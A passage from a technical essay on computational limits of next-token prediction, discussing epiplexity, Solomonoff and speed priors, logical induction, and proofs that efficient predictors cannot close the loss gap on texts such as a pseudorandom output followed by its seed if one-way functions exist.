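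Later work confirms that prediction loss does not determine what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's account of its losses, describes modern methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. How well developers harness it makes a large difference. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He estimated that, at a fixed loss for the underlying predictor, their scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after its training on text, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as solving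 science problems and writing code. None of this settles Christiano's question, because reinforcement learning can strengthen steps that a model copied from people and can also produce steps that nobody wrote.

### Harder tasks and unfamiliar minds

The reviewer's point about slopes did not satisfy Kulveit. He said he had never disputed that prediction still rewards improvement beyond human level. He objected to Yudkowsky's inference that a different and harder task leads to a different way of thinking. He called this inference locally invalid, meaning that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, whether or not it is true.

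He seems to be right about this. A harder task could push a network towards human methods, if those are an efficient way to predict human text, or away from them. Kulveit thought either could happen, depending on each system's limits and design. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* supports him, suggesting that a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". The child then adds without being aware of predicting anything, and Alexander expects much the same of a model. At a lower level the methods can be strange. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude predicts line breaks by rotating spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. But Alexander thinks human neurons probably do things at least as odd, and cites work on brain cells that track location with doughnut-shaped structures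 in many dimensions.

Kulveit's objections therefore refute the inference about how GPTs think, and also the comparison with being human unless it specifies a threshold. They don't refute the claim that human authorship sets no ceiling, which both he and Christiano accept. But the lottery comparison makes hashes much less useful for forecasting what models will learn, because partial skill at reversing them barely lowers the loss. Anyone who expects training on human text to make models more capable than the people who wrote it has to argue from text like the case histories, where even a slightly better guess lowers the loss.

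## The case that randomness depends on the observer's computing power

Yudkowsky and Kulveit disagreed about what the difficulty of perfect prediction shows. A third view compares a predictor with the best that anyone could do in the same computing time, rather than with a perfect predictor. On this view, the random password after a hash is noise to any predictor that can't reverse the hash, just as a coin flip is. A language model that gives each character of the password its base rate has therefore not failed. Finzi and colleagues set out this view in detail in January 2026, splitting the information in a text into structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and a remainder that the observer can't predict.

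### Randomness with and without a time limit

In classical information theory, randomness is a property of the source rather than of the string it produces. A fair coin produces 1111111111 as often as 0110001011, and the loss on either is 10 bits. In the 1960s mathematicians found a sense in which the second string is more random, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. A very short program can print a million ones, but fewer than one in a million strings can be printed by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

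By this standard, the digits of pi are not random, because a short program prints them. The output of a pseudorandom generator is not random either, because a short program can reproduce it from the seed. John von Neumann wrote in 1951 that people who produce random digits by arithmetic are "in a state of sin". Yet pseudorandom digits work very well in practice. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting program that can use random choices. If quicksort ran measurably slower with pseudorandom numbers than with truly random ones, timing it would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

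Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for how long a program runs, whereas cryptographers ask only whether an efficient test can distinguish a text from random text. Finzi and colleagues turn this yes-or-no question into an amount of information in bits.

### Program length plus remaining loss

Suppose someone wants to send a text in as few bits as possible. The sender can transmit a program that assigns probabilities to texts, followed by the text encoded with those probabilities. The total length is the length of the program plus the length of the encoded text, which is about the program's loss on the text, measured in bits. A more detailed program makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. Statisticians call this a two-part code and choose the model that makes the total shortest.

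Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T(n) for strings of n bits. Within that many steps, a program must be able to compute the probability of any given string, and also to draw a string at random from its distribution. Among the programs that can do both, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average loss on a text X from the source. The two parts of the minimum are the new measures:

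epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The earlier source of As, Bs and Cs has an entropy of 1.5 bits per letter, and a program that treats the letters as equally likely has a loss of 1.585 bits per letter. Suppose storing the right frequencies makes the program 40 bits longer. In a text of 100 letters, the frequencies save only 8.5 bits, so P* leaves them out. In a text of 1,000 letters, they save 85 bits, so P* includes them and the epiplexity is 40 bits higher. Larger datasets typically have more epiplexity because the savings from a more detailed program grow with the amount of data and can exceed its extra length. Time-bounded entropy is close to the achievable loss but not always equal to it, because P* leaves out details that would lengthen the program by more bits than they save.

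A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. A string of n fair coin flips has about n bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can treat all strings as equally likely.

### Theorem 9 and pseudorandom strings

Pseudorandom strings have nearly the same values as coin flips. Theorem 9 of Finzi and colleagues concerns a generator G that stretches a random seed of k bits to n bits. Let ε be the most by which any efficient test can tell its output from true randomness. For observers limited to polynomial time,

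n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c

S(G) ≤ c + nε

where c is a small constant that does not depend on n. For a generator that stretches 256 bits to a million, with a negligible ε, the time-bounded entropy is at least 999,998 bits and the epiplexity is at most c, while the ordinary entropy is at most 256 bits. (Strictly, the theorem concerns what happens as the seed grows, so these figures are an illustration.)

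The proof turns a successful predictor into a test. Suppose an efficient program P often had a loss well below n bits on the generator's output. One could run P on any string and check whether it saves at least t bits, meaning that its loss is at most n − t bits and it gives the string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Because probabilities add up to 1, P can give that much to at most 2^(n−t) of the 2ⁿ possible strings. A truly random string therefore passes the check with a probability of at most 2^−t, which is less than one in a million for a saving of 20 bits. The generator's output can pass with a probability at most ε higher, since otherwise the check would distinguish it from random strings. Adding these probabilities for every t from 1 to n limits the average saving to 1 + nε bits.

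A program that treats all n-bit strings as equally likely has a combined length and loss of at most n + c bits, and the best program can't have a higher total. If the best program's loss is nearly n bits, its length, which is the epiplexity, must be very small.

Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity would not give this result. The generator and its seed together form a short, fast program that prints the string, so the time-limited complexity stays near 256 bits even though the string is hard to predict without the seed.

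### Hashes and stored keys

For a list where each line is a hash followed by its password, the time-bounded entropy can be far lower than a language model's loss. The definition lets a program look at a whole line before giving it a probability. A fast program can hash the password at the end, compare the result with the hash at the start, and give the line its true probability if they match. It can also produce lines by choosing the password first. If the list is long and each password is drawn from 2⁶⁰ equally likely ones, the time-bounded entropy is therefore about 60 bits per line, the same as the ordinary entropy. A language model has to predict the hash before it sees the password, so its loss is about 316 bits per line, with 256 from the hash and 60 from the password.

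Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version, in which a program receives one part of the data and has to predict the other. If nobody can efficiently reverse the hash function, the password has a time-bounded entropy of nearly 60 bits given its hash, while the hash has almost none given the password. The total can therefore depend on which part comes first, which never happens with ordinary entropy. Cryptographers have a related measure, next-bit pseudoentropy, which Mazor and colleagues describe as the total pseudoentropy of each bit given the bits before it. This measure is closer to the task of a model that processes text from left to right.

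Epiplexity also has a complication, because it can include information that no known efficient method could recover from the data. For example, a list might have a thousand lines, each containing a random 128-bit block followed by its encryption under one fixed AES key. A predictor without the key has a loss of 256 bits per line. A program that contains the key has a loss of only 128, and over the whole list this saves far more bits than it takes to store the key and the encryption method. P* therefore contains the key, and the key counts towards the epiplexity.

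The formal definition of epiplexity limits how long a program runs but not how long anyone would need to find it. Finzi and colleagues use a program with a stored key to prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. When they estimate epiplexity from neural networks, however, they count training time toward the limit, and they criticise an earlier measure, V-entropy, for limiting only a model's prediction time. Their estimates therefore fit the phrase "what an observer can learn" better than their definition does.

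### Solomonoff induction

At the opposite extreme is a predictor with no time limit at all. Ray Solomonoff described one in 1964, now known as Solomonoff induction. As Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains, many Bayesians think that nobody can justify a choice of prior probabilities absolutely, so there can be no universal method of learning. Solomonoff's approach promises one. It gives a string x the weight

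M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol, one divides the weight of the text with that symbol added by the weight of the text so far. Programs whose output disagrees with the text drop out of the calculation.

Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *The New AI* why this works. For every source μ whose probabilities a computer can calculate, M(x) is at least μ(x) times a constant that does not depend on x. Taking logarithms shows that the total excess loss is at most roughly the length of the shortest program for the source, however long the text gets.

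Suppose a 5,000-bit program can produce the list of hashes and passwords, given random bits to choose the passwords with. Then the total excess loss of Solomonoff induction on the list is at most about 5,000 bits. A predictor that can't reverse the hash has an excess loss of 256 bits on every line, so Solomonoff induction could do that badly on only about twenty lines. After that it would in effect be reversing hashes, because once it has seen a hash, nearly all the remaining weight is on programs that print the right password next.

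A program's weight in M does not depend on its running time, so one that needs a trillion years has the same weight as an equally short one that finishes at once. No computer can calculate M exactly. An efficient version, even one limited to sources that run quickly, would threaten cryptography. *Learning with Simulators*, a 2026 paper, notes that being able to compute the probabilities in such a universal distribution efficiently would be roughly equivalent to one-way functions not existing. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) cites a similar result from 1990, that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when one-way functions exist. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) proves that a fast method of estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would yield a fast method of extrapolating sequences.

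### The speed prior

Schmidhuber proposed a prior that takes computing time into account. His speed prior rests on the postulate that all the strings no method can compute within time t have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant:

S(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length, so a program that runs for a million steps is weighted as if it were about 20 bits longer.

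The speed prior penalizes the time needed to print a text, not the time needed to predict it, so it does not treat hashes as noise. A program that chooses a password, hashes it and prints both is fast, so it keeps nearly all its weight. If the 5,000-bit program prints a million lines in ten billion steps, the time penalty adds only 33 bits to the limit on total excess loss. An exact calculation of this speed prior would therefore reverse the hashes too.

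Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for sources where a fast program can estimate the probability of any opening stretch of text to within a constant factor. The bound does not cover the hash list, because such a program would reveal the passwords. One could append a guess for a password's first bit to its hash, check whether the probability is zero, and continue bit by bit. But the speed prior's formula gives a separate bound for the hash list, as the 33 bits show.

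The only difficulty is computing the prior. Filan and colleagues show that computing Schmidhuber's original version takes at most exponential time, that computing their own takes at most doubly exponential time, and that no polynomial-time program can closely approximate either. To prove the last result, they suppose such a program exists and construct a sequence whose next bit is always the one the program considers less likely. A fast program can print this sequence, so a predictor based on the speed prior should make few errors on it. But the predictor gets every bit wrong, which is a contradiction.

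Schmidhuber's version is only an apparent exception. It takes polynomial time to compute along any sequence that a fast program prints, which seems to include the output of a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed. But the running time given in the proof contains the factor 2^(2|p|), where |p| is the length of the program, including the seed. With a 256-bit seed, this factor is at least 2⁵¹².

Hashes count as noise only if the predictor's own running time is limited. Filan and colleagues describe a method with such a limit, which Vovk published in 1989. It fixes a polynomial time limit and a program length limit in advance, then predicts every source whose probabilities a program can compute within those limits. The predictor itself runs in polynomial time, so it can't reverse a one-way function.

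### Probabilities for facts nobody has computed

A predictor that lacks the computing power to work out a password still has to give each possible character a probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory gives little help with this. Bayes' theorem can deal with uncertainty about a program's input, but not with the uncertainty of someone who knows the program and its input and hasn't had time to compute the output.

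In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from mathematics alone, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't follow this rule, and can sensibly give 7 a probability of 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues justify such probabilities by imagining a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that if the prices missed a pattern that an efficient method can find, a clever trader would use the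 method to exploit the market.

The result most relevant to hashes concerns sequences of statements that are easy to write down but hard to decide. Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true statements tends to p in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities for these statements also tend to p. Their example uses digits of pi at positions that grow extraordinarily fast. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the probability that each is a 7 tends to 10%. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy every share and collect an average of 10 cents on each. With more time, the inductor can calculate a particular digit, and the probability that it is a 7 then goes to 0 or 1.

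The theorem also covers statements that come in ever longer blocks, each entirely true or entirely false depending on whether a distant digit of pi is even. Someone who says 50% each time may see a billion true statements in a row and look badly calibrated, although nobody could have done better. For these cases it uses a weaker test of randomness, which considers only subsequences spaced widely enough for the reasoner to learn one answer before the next statement comes. The reasoner's probabilities still tend to 50%.

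The same reasoning supports predicting the characters of a hashed password at their base rates, which is also how a bounded predictor minimises its loss. However, the theorem holds only in the limit, so it does not guarantee sensible probabilities for any particular hash. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if all its probabilities on the 23rd day were replaced with zero.

### Text that a limited judge can't tell apart

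The computing power of whoever judges a model's text also matters. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies judges, called distinguishers, that receive a document up to some point and then the next k tokens, which come from either the real document or a model. A distinguisher outputs 0 or 1, and its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens and for the real ones.

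The proof covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a working memory. The method trains a network to the lowest next-token loss possible at its size, then does the same with a slightly larger network. If the larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k per token, the smaller one is kept, and no distinguisher within a chosen limit on size and running time has an advantage above ε against it. When the starting size is chosen at random from a large enough range, trying two sizes is enough with a probability of at least 0.9. The size of the network depends on k, ε and the size of the distinguisher, but not on the length of the document.

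The proof uses any remaining flaw to improve the model. If a distinguisher has an advantage of α, lowering the probability of every k-token continuation it flags and rescaling the rest reduces the loss by at least α²/4k per token. A slightly larger network can make this correction. So if the extra size would reduce a network's loss by less than ε²/4k per token, no distinguisher has an advantage above ε. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.00036 bits per token. Nobody has to identify the distinguishers, because minimising the loss works against all of them at once.

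This seems to conflict with the difficulty of factoring. A small distinguisher can multiply the numbers that follow "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" and flag a wrong answer, so a network that passes the test would almost always have to give the right factors. Yet Cao and Vempala use this prompt as an example of one that an efficient left-to-right model can't complete once the numbers are large enough.

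There is no contradiction, because under the theorem the network's size is polynomial in k but its running time can grow exponentially. To rescale the probabilities, the network must sum them over every possible continuation. With one token per digit, a 135-digit prime has about 10¹³⁵ possible continuations, and a network with time to consider them all could factor by brute force. The guarantee is therefore more useful for patterns that a judge can check within a few tokens, such as points of grammar, than for the factors of an RSA number.

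### A standard that changes with the observer

One objection to the third view is that the best bounded predictor depends on the time limit. A graphics card can find the factors of RSA-100 in under two minutes, so they are fully predictable to a predictor that has five minutes, but random to one that has a hundredth of a second for each token. The kind of network matters too. Finzi and colleagues allow other restrictions to replace their time limit, such as considering only the models that a given training method can produce with a given architecture. A text may then be random to a network that must answer at once but not to one that can write out intermediate steps.

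Allowing any polynomial time limit doesn't pick out a single best predictor either. For every polynomial-time predictor, some other polynomial-time program prints a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step, by the same argument that Filan and colleagues used against fast speed priors. Vovk's method avoids this only by fixing its limits in advance, and it can fail on sources that need a larger polynomial. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* also proves that very powerful computable predictors must be complex, even with unlimited time and data, and suggests limiting the time needed to generate each symbol.

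Finzi and colleagues would accept most of this, since they call it an essential property of their approach that information is "observer dependent". On their view, a text has no definite amount of randomness until someone specifies the observer. The amount is then not a matter of opinion, because fixing the limit on computing power and the programming language determines the best program, even if nobody has found it.

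The choice of time limit also matters much less for strong cryptography than for medium-sized products. A computer that tried a trillion keys per second for a billion years would test about 3 × 10²⁸ of the 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys. Unless a shortcut exists, every realistic time limit therefore gives practically the same answer.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Nobody can search all the programs that run within a given time, so a trained network's loss shows only that the best program does at least about as well. If a network has a loss of 2 bits per token on some text, a better program with the same time limit might have a loss of 1. Only a proof about every such program could rule that out, and for hashes and ciphertexts these proofs depend on unproved assumptions about which functions are hard to reverse.

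## Whether any efficient predictor could close the gap

In October 2026 Mazor and colleagues published a proof that, assuming one-way functions exist, every efficient next-token predictor has a large excess loss on a certain text. One efficient program can write this text, and another can compress it to its entropy. They also explain that if the assumption failed badly enough, efficient predictors could get close to the ideal loss on any text that an efficient program can write.

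### A seed printed after its output

To produce the text, a program draws a random n-bit seed x, stretches it to 2n bits with a pseudorandom generator g, and prints g(x) followed by x. With n = 256, it prints 512 bits of output and then the 256-bit seed. The generator requires no assumption beyond the existence of one-way functions, because Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) showed in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* how to build such a generator from any one-way function.

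Only the seed x is random, so the text has n bits of entropy. The text can be compressed to exactly n bits by keeping x and discarding the rest, and running g on x restores it. Both compression and decompression are fast.

The ideal predictor's total loss is also n bits, here 256. Only 2²⁵⁶ of the 2⁵¹² possible first blocks can come from the generator. The ideal predictor rules out seeds that don't fit as it reads, and after about 256 bits very few are left. From then on it has almost no loss, even on the seed at the end. An efficient predictor can't do this search in the time it has. If it treats every bit as a coin flip, it loses 768 bits, 512 more than the ideal predictor.

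Theorem 4.3 of Mazor and colleagues limits how much any efficient predictor can improve on that. For every ε above zero, once n is large enough, every efficient next-token model has

excess loss ≥ (1 − ε)n

With ε = 0.1 and a 256-bit seed, this would be about 230 bits.

### Why a better model would break the generator

Suppose some efficient model did better, with an excess loss below (1 − ε)n. Average excess loss is never negative on either block, so the excess on the first block alone is also below (1 − ε)n. The seed determines the first block, so that block's entropy is at most n. The model's average loss on the generator's output is therefore below (2 − ε)n. For ε = 0.1 and n = 256, this is 486.4 bits, compared with 512 for coin-flip guessing.

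Such a model would provide a test for pseudorandomness. For any string y of 2n bits, multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive bit gives M(y), the probability the model assigns to the whole string. The string passes if M(y) is at least 2^(c−2n), which means the model's loss on it is at most 2n − c bits. The constant c must be large enough that 2^−c is below ε/2. For ε = 0.1, c = 5 is enough, so a 512-bit string passes if the model's loss on it is at most 507 bits.

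Truly random strings seldom pass. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in 2^c can have a probability at least 2^c times the average. Here that is one in 32, or 3.1%.

The generator's output passes more often. If the average loss is below 486.4 bits, and no loss is negative, then fewer than 486.4/507 of the outputs can have a loss above 507. That is 95.9%, so at least 4.1% pass. The general formula for this minimum is

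(εn − c) / (2n − c)

which approaches ε/2 as n grows. Since 2^−c is smaller than ε/2, the difference between the two pass rates does not shrink to nothing. Someone with a few thousand strings could tell whether they came from the generator or from coin flips. But the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out any efficient test that can do this, so the model can't exist.

The difference is only one percentage point here because the imagined model barely beats the bound. A model with an excess of 50 bits would have an average loss below 306 bits on the first block. If the test passes strings with a loss of 492 bits or less, at least 37% of the generator's outputs pass, but only about one random string in a million does. Finzi and colleagues use much the same test in their proof about pseudorandom strings, where the model's low loss also distinguishes the generator's outputs from random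 strings.

The argument doesn't use the loss on the seed, so the bound would hold even if an efficient predictor had no loss on the last n bits. For a well-designed generator, the true excess is probably close to 2n, because recovering the seed is also hard. This doesn't follow from the theorem, since some generators reveal part of the seed. For example, a generator could split its seed into two halves, output the first half unchanged, and stretch only the second. The output would still look random, because the first half is random, but a predictor could copy half the seed from it.

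The text ends with the seed x only so that a compressor can use it. If the text were g(x) alone, a predictor would have just as much trouble, but so would a compression program, which would have to work out x to shorten the text. A compressor can read the seed at the end before it starts, but a left-to-right predictor reaches it only after it has had to predict g(x).

### Compression that keeps dictionary order

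Any predictor can serve as a compression program, with at most 2 extra bits. Theorem 4.3 shows that the reverse is false in general, because the text with the seed has a perfect code but no good efficient predictor. Mazor and colleagues prove that the reverse holds for monotone codes, in which texts that come earlier in dictionary order also have earlier codewords. They consider only codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another.

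Suppose a source prints two letters, each A or B, with this code:

AA = 0, AB = 10, BA = 110, BB = 111

The codewords are in the same order as the texts. We can turn the code into a predictor by considering what text we would get if we chose each bit with a fair coin flip and decoded the result. Of the eight possible strings of three bits, four begin with 0 and decode to AA, two begin with 10 and decode to AB, and BA and BB get one each. Six of the eight give a text that begins with A, so the predictor gives A a probability of 3/4 as the first letter. Four of those six continue with another A, so it then gives A a probability of 2/3 as the second letter. The total loss on AA is log₂(4/3) + log₂(3/2) = 1 bit, which is the length of its codeword.

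Because the code is monotone, the bit strings that decode to texts with a particular beginning form an unbroken run, such as 000 to 101 for texts that begin with A. A program can find each end of the run by binary search. At each step, it decodes the string halfway along the remaining range, compares the text with that beginning, and discards the half that can't contain the end. For strings of 1,000 bits, this takes about 1,000 steps, whereas decoding every string would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The two ends give the number of strings in the run. To get the probability of a next token, the program divides the number for the beginning plus that token by the number for the beginning alone.

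If a monotone code is on average δ bits longer than the entropy, the resulting model has an excess loss of at most δ. Conversely, a model with an excess loss of δ gives a monotone code at most δ + 2 bits above the entropy.

The code for the text with the seed is not monotone, because it sorts texts by seed, while dictionary order sorts them by g(x), which comes first in the text. The seeds whose outputs begin with a given string are spread over the whole range with no usable pattern. One could estimate their share by trying random seeds if the string had four bits, but hardly any seed tried would fit a string of 100 bits.

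If the seed comes before the output on the page, the same code is monotone, because dictionary order now depends on the seed. Prediction also becomes easy, because a model can give each bit of the seed a probability of 1/2, then compute the output and predict it with no loss. Both versions contain the same 768 bits and have the same entropy, but the excess loss is zero when the seed comes first.

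Mazor and colleagues think this helps explain why predictors built from ordinary compression programs work poorly. One such method, from Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, compares how much longer the compressed text becomes with each possible next token. Lengths come in whole bits, so the predicted probability of one token can be equal to another's, or two or four times as large, but not one and a half times. If a source prints 0 60% of the time and 1 40% of the time, the best available prediction is two thirds and one third. This rounding adds 0.014 bits per token, or 14,000 bits over a million tokens. The monotone method works with codewords for complete texts, so it rounds only once.

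### If every function were easy to reverse

Whether every efficient writer can be turned into an efficient predictor depends on whether one-way functions exist. If they do, the text with the seed is a counterexample. If they fail to exist in a strong enough sense, a 1989 result by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby gives a method that works for every efficient writer.

The strong sense concerns infinitely-often one-way functions. An ordinary one-way function is hard to invert at every large input length, while an infinitely-often one only has to be hard to invert at infinitely many lengths and might be easy at all the others. Impagliazzo and Luby's method requires that neither kind exists.

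Any efficient program that writes random text turns a string of random bits r into a page. After reading the start of a page, a predictor has to work out what share of the r values that could have produced it would print a 1 next. If it could pick such values at random, it could estimate that share by running the program on each and counting. An algorithm that reverses functions can find a suitable r, but it might return the same one every time or return unusual ones too often. Impagliazzo and Luby therefore apply the algorithm to a function that outputs the start of the page together with some bits of a random hash of r, which is a simpler kind of hash than SHA-256. Because the algorithm also has to match those bits, its choice of r is close to random.

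On a list of hashes and passwords, r is the password, and the method amounts to reversing the hash. The method also works on any other text that an efficient program can write. For any error rate of 1/n, 1/n² and so on, it gives an efficient predictor whose probabilities are nearly correct in all but that fraction of cases.

Mazor and colleagues state the error as a statistical distance, which is the largest difference that any test, even one with unlimited time, could find between how often it accepts the model's texts and how often it accepts real ones. A small distance does not by itself guarantee a small loss. If a model gave a probability of zero to a text that appears once in a million pages, its average loss would be infinite. Mixing in a little uniform guessing fixes this. Suppose the texts are 1,000 bits long and the distance is one in a million. If uniform guessing makes up a millionth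 of the mixture, the loss on any text is at most about 1,020 bits, and the average excess loss is at most about 0.002 bits.

Proving that the gap exists would also prove P ≠ NP. If some efficiently generated text kept every efficient predictor from closing the gap, infinitely-often one-way functions would have to exist, and they can't exist if P = NP. Anyone who expects efficient predictors to close the gap on all such text must also expect them to break every cipher and generator that relies on one-way functions, at least at some key lengths.

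### One-way permutations and a much smaller guarantee

Finzi and colleagues also prove that order matters, but their Theorem 13 guarantees a far smaller gap. It concerns a one-way permutation f, which is a one-way function that turns each n-bit input into a different n-bit output. Let X be a random input and Y = f(X). For observers limited to polynomial time,

H(X | Y) + H(Y) > H(Y | X) + H(X) + ω(log n)

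Here H is time-bounded entropy, which excludes the program length counted as epiplexity. The left side is for reading the output first, and the right side is for reading the input first. The term ω(log n) stands for a quantity that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log₂ n as n grows. For n = 256, log₂ n is only 8 bits.

The output of a permutation is truly random if its input is, so even the ideal predictor loses n bits on whichever block comes first, and the whole gap is on the second. In Theorem 4.3, by contrast, the first block is twice as long as the seed and only looks random, and the proven gap is on that block.

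The logarithm comes from a short argument. Let q be the probability that a model gives to the right x after reading f(x). Sampling a guess from the model inverts f with probability equal to the average of q. Because f is one-way, this average eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. The average of the loss, log₂(1/q), is at least the logarithm of 1 divided by the average of q, so it eventually exceeds every multiple of log₂ n. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument for every one-way function, including those where several inputs share an output.

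The argument can't prove much more, because a one-way function may reveal most of its input. For example, a permutation on 10,000 bits can apply a one-way permutation to the last 100 and output the other 9,900 unchanged. If the scrambled part always has about √n bits, where n is the input length, the new function is still one-way, since no one can efficiently recover the whole input. But a predictor can copy the 9,900 unchanged bits and lose at most 100 bits on the rest.

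Theorem 13 has to hold for every one-way permutation, including leaky ones like this. Mazor and colleagues only needed to find one text with a large gap, so they could choose a generator, whose output has to look random in every bit. The assumption behind Theorem 13 also implies that such a text exists. A pseudorandom generator can be built by applying the permutation repeatedly to a random seed and printing one hard-to-guess bit from each result. Printing the generator's output before its seed gives an excess loss of nearly n bits.

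Finzi and colleagues add that an efficient model that correctly predicts f(x) from x can't obey Bayes' rule. The rule gives the probability of x after f(x) as

P(x | f(x)) = P(f(x) | x) × P(x) / P(f(x))

For a permutation with random inputs, the first term on the right is 1 and the other two are both 2^−n, so the left side is 1. A model that followed the rule would therefore invert the function. An efficient model cannot do this, so the probabilities it gives for the two directions must be inconsistent.

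### Next-bit pseudoentropy

Both theorems concern texts constructed for the purpose. For other texts, next-bit pseudoentropy gives an exact condition for when a gap exists. To define it for a text of m bits, one picks a position at random and replaces the bit there with a substitute that may be more random. If no efficient test can tell the two apart, even given all the earlier bits, the real bit is in practice as unpredictable as the substitute. The next-bit pseudoentropy is m times the highest average entropy that such a substitute can have, given the earlier bits.

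In the text with the seed, coin flips can replace any of the first 2n bits without an efficient test detecting the change. The next-bit pseudoentropy is therefore at least 2n, although the ordinary entropy is n.

Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved in 2012 that, apart from negligible errors, the next-bit pseudoentropy exceeds the entropy by δ bits exactly when every efficient model has an excess loss of at least δ. The next-bit pseudoentropy is therefore the lowest loss that an efficient model can achieve. So for any text, either an efficient model gets close to the ideal loss, or one could replace some of the tokens with more random ones and no efficient test would detect the change.

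Mazor and colleagues deduce from this and their own result on codes that next-bit pseudoentropy is within 2 bits of the shortest average length that an efficient monotone code can reach. Earlier work had shown only that if no efficient code can get a text below k bits, its next-bit pseudoentropy is at least k − 2. The converse fails for ordinary codes if one-way functions exist. For example, the text with the seed compresses to n bits but has a pseudoentropy of at least 2n.

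Arnon and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even when a model only has to produce the next token, without reporting exact probabilities. The same pseudoentropy gap determines how closely the best efficient model of this kind can match the text. Cao and Vempala prove a specific bound for lines that give a product and then its prime factors. If factoring is hard, then for large enough numbers every efficient left-to-right model writes lines whose statistical distance from the real ones is at least 0.99, because a model that came closer would correctly factor a fixed share of random products.

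Writing in a different order avoids this problem. Arnon and colleagues consider models that can insert a token anywhere, and these can write the primes first and then insert the product in front of them. Private memory can also help. A model that stores a 256-bit seed there can print the generator's output, but a model without memory can't, whatever fixed order it fills the positions in. Arnon and colleagues prove that a model without memory can imitate one with k bits of it but has to be about 2^k times larger, which is feasible for 10 bits but not for 256.

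Insertion and memory help a model write its own lines but not predict someone else's, because the model was never given that person's seed or primes.

### A formula followed by its solution

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, had earlier proved a limit on next-token prediction from a different assumption. Their text consists of logical formulas, each followed by a solution. One formula is

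(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

and one solution is 1101, which makes A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false. Checking a solution is quick. Deciding whether a formula has any solution is the satisfiability problem, and a fast general method for it would prove that P = NP.

Given a formula, predicting the probability that its solution starts with 1 can be as hard as satisfiability itself. Take any formula φ and add a new variable S at the front to make the formula "not S, or φ". This formula always has a solution, because when S is false the other variables can take any values. It has a solution that starts with 1 (S true) exactly when φ is solvable. An accurate predictor would therefore show whether φ has a solution by whether it gave a first digit of 1 a probability above zero.

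Lin and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time program can solve satisfiability, even with a helpful string of polynomial length for each problem size. The string represents a network's trained weights. The assumption covers weights found by any method, so unlimited data and computing power during training would not help. To succeed, a network would need the number of weights to grow faster than any polynomial, for instance to store a table of all the answers. Mazor and colleagues give their predictors the same kind of help, so Theorem 4.3 also applies to trained networks, however long the training.

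Lin and colleagues show that no standard next-token model can give positive probability to every line that contains a formula and a correct solution, and zero to all other lines, even though a short program can check whether a line qualifies. They also prove that for some text, no efficient model can get every probability right to within any fixed factor, even if it can use random numbers.

These results imply much less about average loss. Suppose φ has 20 variables and a single solution. The new formula then has 1,048,577 solutions, and only one of them starts with 1. A model that always assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a first digit of 1 can't distinguish solvable formulas from unsolvable ones, but its excess loss on that digit is about a millionth of a bit. The assumption also requires only that some formulas are hard, and these could be so rare that they hardly affect the average.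 One-way functions lead to a large average gap because they are hard to invert on typical inputs. Lin and colleagues write that they don't know whether most texts of this type share the limit, and that the answer seems closely related to open questions about average difficulty.

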